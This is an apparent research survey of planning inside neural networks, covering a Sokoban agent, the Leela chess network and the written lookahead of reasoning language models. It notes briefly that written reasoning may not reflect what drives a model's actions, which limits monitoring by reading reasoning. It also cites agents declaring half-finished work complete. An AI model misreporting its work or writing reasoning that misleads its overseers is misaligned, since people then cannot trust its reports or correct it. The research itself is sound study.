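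*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) separates plans from search. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network can therefore have a plan without searching.

### A Sokoban agent that improves with time

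Guez and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent that had no built-in simulator or search procedure. They used a model-free method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a separate memory for each square of the board. Three layers update the memory, mostly by combining information from each square and its neighbours. The stack of layers runs three times before every move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

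After a billion steps of training on boards with four boxes, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. An agent with a built-in procedure for simulating 15 steps ahead solved 84%. However, a large conventional network without memory solved 96%, so solving most of these levels is little evidence of planning. Boards with more boxes were a better test. With seven boxes, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%, whereas earlier researchers had reported a 34% loss for the simulating agent.

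Guez and colleagues tested whether extra computation time helps by holding the trained agent still at the start of each level while its network kept running. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not help a simpler network with memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and measured a gain of 4.7 percentage points from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. On the levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them, which could block the other boxes.

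The agent had also learned to gain extra time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a penalty of 0.1. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. Read with a probe, the agent's plan was worse than usual when a circle started and improved about 60% faster during it. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the team replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, a pattern that accidental wandering would not produce.

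An explicit search procedure still helped on the hardest levels. Guez and colleagues found that a larger DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of testing, while a tree search guided by a much smaller DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan in the agent's activations. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, so it could hardly work out a route itself. Both did far better than probes given the board instead. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, with some gaps and mistakes. When the team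 held the agent still for five steps, the routes became more accurate as the network kept running.

The team then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They altered the activations along the short route to encode that the agent would never go there, and those at the start of the long route to encode the agent's first move along it. When made in the last layer, these changes led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

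The plans also emerged at the same time as the benefit from waiting. Over the first 50 million steps of training, the versions of the agent whose plans were easiest to read tended to solve the most additional levels when given five steps to wait.

Handmade levels are an easy test, so Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the interventions on hard standard levels. Accuracy in the next table is an F1 score, which is 100 if the probe finds every instance with no false alarms. In the last column, an intervention is successful if the team could get the agent to take at least one alternative to what it was going to do.

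| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Average success of interventions | Success with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Directions of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicted fairly accurately which box the agent would move next, but changing the activations it read rarely changed which box the agent moved. The network evidently contains this information but doesn't rely on it in that form. The network does rely on the directions in which boxes will move, which the probe could predict with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. In many of the failed interventions, the agent did not follow a plan that would have pushed a box into a position from which it could never reach a target. When the team stopped interfering, the agent usually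 returned to a better plan.

Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a DRC that plays Minipacman and in a Sokoban network without memory. Hamrick and colleagues had found that MCTS added little to their trained network in Minipacman. Their network had a different design, but it may already have been doing some planning internally, so a small benefit from external search can't rule out planning.

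### How the network builds a route

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to individual parts of the DRC. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, store routes. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares to reach its target, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares on the route and a "right" channel at the next two. Some channels hold moves that are about to happen and others hold moves for much later, so two boxes' plans can cross the same square at different times.

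When the team erased the information these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and targets. Its learned weights then extend each piece a few squares at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The route usually continues straight and turns mainly when the way ahead is blocked. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets another route develop. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger wins. When the team cut the connections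 between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The team found the same main components in four other networks it had trained separately.

The DRC marks routes on a single map of the current board, whereas MCTS grows a tree of possible future states. It builds many sections of these routes at once and joins those that meet, which suits a puzzle where most moves affect only a few neighbouring squares. The network still contains part of a model of the puzzle, because its weights encode where a push will move a box and which pushes are impossible.

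The DRC also usually prefers short routes, because it finishes connecting them first. A route's strength in the network doesn't depend on its length, whereas a conventional search would give a longer route a lower score because each step reduces the agent's reward. The researchers confirmed the effect of timing by making the longer of two routes connect first, which led the agent to take it.

It is less clear whether all this amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the time a level required was unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. The 2025 paper shows rival routes competing and calls the DRC a mesa-optimizer. The DRC meets part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it has alternatives and a mechanism that selects among them. But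 the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. The nearest thing in the DRC is the positive activity at targets and negative activity at obstacles, so the label fits only if the definition is read loosely.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained DRC and asked them whether it plans. Without internet access, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. They did best on the probes and worse on the interventions, and they did not find that the plan grows from both ends. This is only weak independent support, because the models behind the agents may have seen the original paper in training.

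### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network faces a harder problem, because its plans have to allow for an opponent. It also has no memory for carrying a plan from one move to the next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version that passes each position once through 15 layers. To test positions where lookahead was most likely to occur, they started with 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not.

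The third move here is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, because the count includes both players' moves. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

In the patching test, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would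 lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

They also found that one of the network's 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares, carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position.

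These results are hard to explain without some form of lookahead, at least in the chosen puzzles, but they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the effects were weaker in other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. In a post about the paper, Jenner called the evidence clear but thought the results were only mildly useful for AI safety.

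### Where the evidence fades

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the same tests to longer puzzles and found some evidence that Leela represents the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh is the player's own fourth move. The probes became less accurate with each further move, and for the seventh they were poor, though still better than for a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

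The evidence also depends heavily on the kind of puzzle. Patching the square of the fifth move had a strong effect when the opponent's previous reply captured on the square the player had just moved to, but almost no effect when that reply went to the same square as the fifth move. The head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when checkmate is near, and another head seems to play a similar role in other positions. Probes can read the opponent's replies from the network, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect.

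Cruz also found signs that Leela considers alternatives. In 609 positions, the network gave two different first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, as expected if the later move counted in favour of its own line. Cruz still could not tell whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and the distinction may not be sharp in a network that learned to imitate a search.

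A seven-move limit roughly fits the checkmate results of Miłosz and colleagues. Their later Leela network solved most forced mates in four, which take seven moves counting both players, but only a little over half of the mates in five. The networks differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Lookahead inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows this for Leela. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek passed the activations after each layer straight to the part of the network that chooses a move, to see what it would have played without the remaining layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the network finally chose another.

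Leela's lookahead still worked in the puzzles that the network failed to solve. Future moves were readable and had effects like those in solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller. In 97% of cases, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The late layers had shifted towards safer play, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When the team altered the activations to counter this shift, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

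*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. In a position where White can checkmate immediately with the queen, the network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it gave too much weight to defence. The study also found that the network evaluates different candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways.

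MCTS would find an immediate checkmate as soon as it tried the move, because the rules of chess would end the game there. Inside the network, the result of lookahead is one of several influences on the choice of move, and a heuristic that usually works can outweigh it. Such a planner would play well in typical positions but be unreliable when the right plan looks reckless.

### Whether the number of layers limits the plan

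Each layer of a network can use only what earlier layers have computed. If imagining each move takes one layer, a 15-layer network can't look more than 15 moves ahead, and it probably needs some of those layers for other work. This is why Garfinkel thought internal planning would require a huge number of layers. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess experiments, adding layers stopped helping after about eight, which might mean that deeper lookahead is hard to train in such networks.

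Recurrence, or running the same layers repeatedly, removes this limit. The DRC performs only nine layers of computation in sequence before a move, but its memory keeps the unfinished plan. Six waiting steps add another 54 layers of computation, and the plan keeps developing as the agent plays. This lets a network with so few layers plan 50 steps ahead.

A network can also look further per layer by working in parallel. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied the problem of finding a path through a set of points with one-way connections. Suppose every point already has a record of which points are within four steps. If each point now combines its record with the records of the points on it, it has a list of everything within eight steps. One layer can do this for all points at once, so each further layer doubles the distance. Ma and Sojoudi proved that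 a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 33 for eight and 4,097 for fifteen.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The paper's result about training covers only a two-layer network, which learns to explore paths one step at a time as it writes out its route. The construction also needs a full list of the connections and room to store a record for every point. A maze or a Sokoban board is small enough for something like this, but there are too many possible positions within ten moves of chess to list. Planning in chess may therefore be limited more by how many possibilities a network can represent at once than by how many layers it has. That would fit the short, patchy lookahead in Leela and the long plans in the DRC.

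### New levels and new goals

The DRC's method works to a limited extent on boards unlike those it trained on. The original network accepts only 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage with probes that read the next move from its memory. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. In simple zigzag corridors, it solved every board up to 15×15 but none that were 16×16 or larger, however long it waited.

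The later study suggests that long routes fail because activity along them becomes too weak to persist. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level. The method therefore works at longer distances than training had tuned it for, but it took researchers who understood the mechanism to make the adjustment.

More recent papers find elements of planning in other agents. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals in a grid world. The training data did not label the subgoals, but probes in the middle of the network identified them with about 50% accuracy. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a reward at the end of an episode can be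 enough to teach a network to search a hidden tree, without examples to copy. After training on trees one and two levels deep, the network can also search deeper ones. This agent searches by acting, moving down a branch and coming back if it fails, so its method would be dangerous or useless where a wrong step can't be undone.

The Sokoban tests varied the board size and the number of boxes, but the agent's goal was always to push boxes onto targets. Its routes begin at targets because training produced weights that respond to how targets look, and the weights that extend routes encode how boxes move. Wentworth's general searcher, by contrast, would accept a description of any problem from a broad class. To test whether the DRC has learned anything that general, researchers could train it on levels with two kinds of target and a signal showing which kind counts, then introduce a third kind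 with little further training. If the agent learned the new goal quickly while the weights that extend its routes stayed the same, its planning would be at least partly separate from its goal.

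## Whether language models that reason at length look far ahead

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model accepts a written description of almost any problem. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often considers possible futures, such as "if I move here, the opponent has to block there." Written lookahead is much easier to read than a plan in a network's activations, but it can mislead, because a model can write out a long line of play and then choose its move for other reasons.

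### How writing can work as search

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It produces each token in one pass through the network, then reads that token as part of its input. A model that has written down a move and the likely reply can evaluate the resulting position, go back to the start and try another move. The text stores the options examined so far, as the tree does in MCTS. This is search while acting, since the model's weights stay fixed, and a user can extend the search by letting the model write for longer.

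Useful reasoning need not contain any search, though. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked why rewarding only the final result would teach a model to think at all, since thinking earns nothing and changes nothing outside the model. They give the agent a thought state alongside its situation. At each step it either acts on the world or takes a thought action, which changes only the thought state. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far. Training replaces an action with a thought only if

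γ · v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

where v(s, τ) is the reward the agent expects from situation s in thought state τ, and τ′ is its thought state after thinking. The factor γ is the price of waiting one step.

Suppose the delivery robot has two habits, and its thought state determines which one it follows. One habit always heads for the desk, even from the corridor, and the other heads for the office. With γ = 0.9, following the desk habit from the junction is worth 2, while thinking to switch to the office habit is worth 0.9 × 4.05 = 3.65, so the robot learns to think first. If both habits led to the desk, thinking would be worth only 1.8, and the robot would learn not to do it.

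Reward alone therefore teaches an agent to think only if thinking can bring out better behavior that the agent is already capable of. Hanna and Corrado also proved that the best possible policy never thinks, because it takes the right action immediately. In their example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions first learned to think before moving, then to think only when far from the goal, and finally not to think at all. A language model can hardly learn the right immediate answer to every question, so thinking remains useful.

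To test whether real models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado gave 11 open models sums of five four-digit numbers. Including the running totals in the prompt raised every model's accuracy, in one case from 5% to 96%. Because the prompt supplied correct totals and left the model a single addition, the test shows that models can use good intermediate results, but not that they would produce them.

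### Search trees from a board game

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, examined whether the future moves that models write about affect the moves they choose. They used four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns. They chose it partly because it probably appears much less often than chess in the models' training data.

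Each pair of the 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. The companies behind 13 of the models release only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, including DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen3 models. These produced 9,696 reasoning traces. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of candidate first moves, expected replies, and so on. When checked against 140 trees drawn up by a person, GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases.

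Models that searched more won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two effort settings with the same weights, and it built larger trees and won more often at the higher setting. But none of the models looked far ahead. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, counting both players' moves, with a mean of 1.78. An earlier study estimated that people playing the same game look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with better players looking further. The comparison is rough because the earlier researchers inferred depth from people's moves with a statistical model, while Chen and colleagues counted only what the language models had written.

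Models that considered more first moves tended to win more (p = 0.0025). After controlling for that, search depth did not significantly predict winning (p = 0.82). The analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth, though, because it covered only 14 models, and those that searched broadly also tended to search deeply.

### Whether the models used what they wrote

The team then compared several formulas for predicting a model's move from its tree. Each formula starts with a simple score, h, for any position. The score counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a row for each player and gives credit for pieces near the centre. The formulas differ in how far they rely on deeper positions:

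V(s) = (1 − w) · h(s) + w · V(best next position)

The best next position has the highest value if the model is to move and the lowest if the opponent is. At the end of a line, V equals h. The formula uses the whole tree when w = 1, as a chess engine would, and is myopic when w = 0, scoring only the position right after the model's own move.

Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the opponent's best reply lowers the score to −3. Move B scores 3 at first and 2 after the reply, so the myopic formula favours A and the whole-tree formula favours B. The two moves are equal at w = 2/7, or about 0.29.

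The myopic formula fitted better than the whole-tree formula for all 13 models with enough usable traces. On turns where only one of the two predicted the actual move, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the whole-tree formula 512 times. When the team fitted w to the data, it was close to zero for every model. A formula restricted to the moves the model had considered did better than one that scored every legal move, so the first moves in the tree did matter. In the study of people, the full-search formula had predicted moves better.

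A second analysis used a more general score, in case the first had favoured the myopic formula. The best w was zero for ten of the 13 models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. Of these values, only 0.44 is large enough to change the choice between A and B. Some models therefore seem to give a little weight to what they foresee.

A myopic player in this sense can still block an opponent who is about to win, because the score counts the opponent's threats. The models that gave those threats more weight won more games.

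A good fit doesn't prove that the deeper lines had no effect on the model's move, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning. They deleted some paragraphs from three models' traces, gave each model back what remained, and had it choose again almost immediately. Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. The next table shows how often the move changed when they also deleted paragraphs about the chosen move.

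| Deleted, besides the announced decision | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only that move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Deleting everything about the most thoroughly discussed alternative changed the move at most 1.2% of the time. The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, but nearly all of the effect comes from paragraphs containing one-move lookahead.

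When the team deleted the lookahead, though, it may have kept some of the results. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached after working through the replies. The fitted formulas don't have this problem and support the same conclusion, so it is probably right for most of these models.

Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the myopia. A transformer may be poor at carrying a value back from the end of a line of moves to its beginning when they are far apart in the text. The models may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing outcomes. They may also be right to give little weight to their predictions of distant moves. Finally, nothing penalizes a model for writing lookahead that it doesn't use, so this behavior can persist.

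The study covers one game and models from 2025, and it leaves out the closed models, which were among the strongest. A model may also do some of its planning without writing it down, as the chess network Leela does. Anyone who monitors AI systems by reading their reasoning may see a long plan that had no influence on the action, or a short one that omits some of the planning.

### When choosing step by step fails

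*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It argues that step-by-step reasoning fails on long tasks because it commits too early to attractive first steps, and that explicit lookahead fixes this.

Most of the experiments use questions about a large network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent could follow one link from the film to the director and another from the director to a birthplace. The team gave the agent a part of the network that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so any failure came from the agent's choices. They kept the language model and the surrounding software the same and compared four ways of choosing links:

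- Step-by-step choice follows the link with the best immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the best total of immediate scores.
- Fixed lookahead simulates two steps for each link and adds up the scores.
- FLARE, the proposed method, runs 16 simulations of MCTS to a depth of three. A language model compares whole simulated paths, and the results determine the value of the first link. The agent follows that link and then searches again.

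The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two agent designs. The last column shows how often the agent began with a trap, a link with a high immediate score that led away from the answer or made the path much longer.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell into a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% |
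| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8% |

Two steps of lookahead provided 56% of FLARE's gain in accuracy on the first two sets, 45% on the third, and 85% of the reduction in traps. FLARE looks only one step further, so its remaining advantage can't be due to depth alone. It also tries many paths instead of one per link and judges each path as a whole.

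Agents usually failed after an early mistake. After its first error, the step-by-step agent reached the answer only 5.4% of the time, compared with 22.4% for fixed lookahead and 29.7% for FLARE. When the team forced every agent to begin with a correct link, the methods did about equally well. When every agent was forced into a trap, all of them failed.

Wang and colleagues also proved that step-by-step choice can do arbitrarily badly. One link may score slightly better than another and lead nowhere, while the other leads to a reward of any size. Beam search fails in the same way if enough dead ends score better than the right path. Lookahead has its own version of the problem, because rewards may lie just beyond its reach. In a task of H steps, an agent that sees k steps ahead can miss as many as

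⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

rewards in the team's construction, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 13 steps, that is four rewards at a depth of two and two rewards at a depth of five. All of these proofs allow the immediate score to be useless as a guide to later rewards. An agent whose score does predict them is in the position of the robot with accurate values, which can safely look one step ahead.

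The paper's title is broader than the experiments support. It uses "reasoning" for a rule that picks the link with the best immediate score, which is very different from a model trained to reason writing thousands of words as it deliberates. The language models were Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024. The tasks are also short. WebQSP questions need one or two links and CWQ questions typically need two to four, so a search of depth three often reaches the answer.

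A further test used ALFWorld, a text-based household game in which some sensible-looking actions lead to dead ends. Adding FLARE to a basic agent raised its success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without explicit search. Here, as in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, training could help about as much as searching while acting.

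The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues found that a few steps of lookahead help when a program ensures that the results influence the first choice. Chen and colleagues found that, without such a program, language models often write lookahead steps that don't influence their choice. Adding a procedure that uses lookahead, or training the model to use it as Chen and colleagues propose, may therefore help more than asking the model to write more of it.

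### How agents finish week-long tasks

Agents built on language models now complete work that takes a person days, which seems hard to do by looking only two or three steps ahead. The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR published its newest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

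The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

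METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. A time horizon does not measure lookahead depth or the reward horizon, which Shah linked to the length of training. It is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

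Long tasks in METR's sense involve more than repetition, since METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Deep search at the start would help little here, because the later problems are not yet visible. The agent needs a sensible next step, a way to check whether it worked, and a record of what it has done.

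Checking its work can make an agent much more likely to complete a long task, even if it looks no further ahead. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. Without checks, it completes the whole task correctly 1.8% of the time. If tests catch every mistake and the agent gets a second try with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 92%. If the tests catch only half of the mistakes, it is 13%.

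Subgoals can shorten a long task in a similar way. Hanna and Corrado trained an agent to cross a small grid to one corner and then return to the opposite one, a task of 14 steps with a single reward at the end. Earlier training had taught the agent to head for either corner after producing the letter for that corner. It learned to produce the first letter, walk to the first corner, produce the second letter and walk back. The two letters were its only thoughts, and it never simulated a step. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing, whether or not they could produce letters.

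The length of task an agent can finish also depends on the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), distinguishes the number of steps in a task from how much text a model can read at once and from what the system remembers between steps. Software that stores notes, runs tools and retries failed steps can help a model finish a long task even when the model can read only part of it at a time. The survey reports that this software often limits task length more than the model does. Typical failures include forgetting an earlier decision, drifting away from the goal and declaring half-finished work complete, none of which is a failure to look far enough ahead.

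This way of working depends on frequent, reliable feedback and on the agent being able to undo its mistakes. It fails in the parts of ALFWorld where one wrong action makes the goal unreachable before the agent notices the mistake, and in chains like the drink-pouring robot's checks, where the early steps bring no encouraging feedback. In both cases, the agent needs lookahead or a well-trained value function.

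Feedback is also scarce in work that calls for judgement. METR's November update included such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them than on coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

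Deeper search might not help with this kind of work, because a model that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one would have the same trouble at the end of every sequence it imagined.
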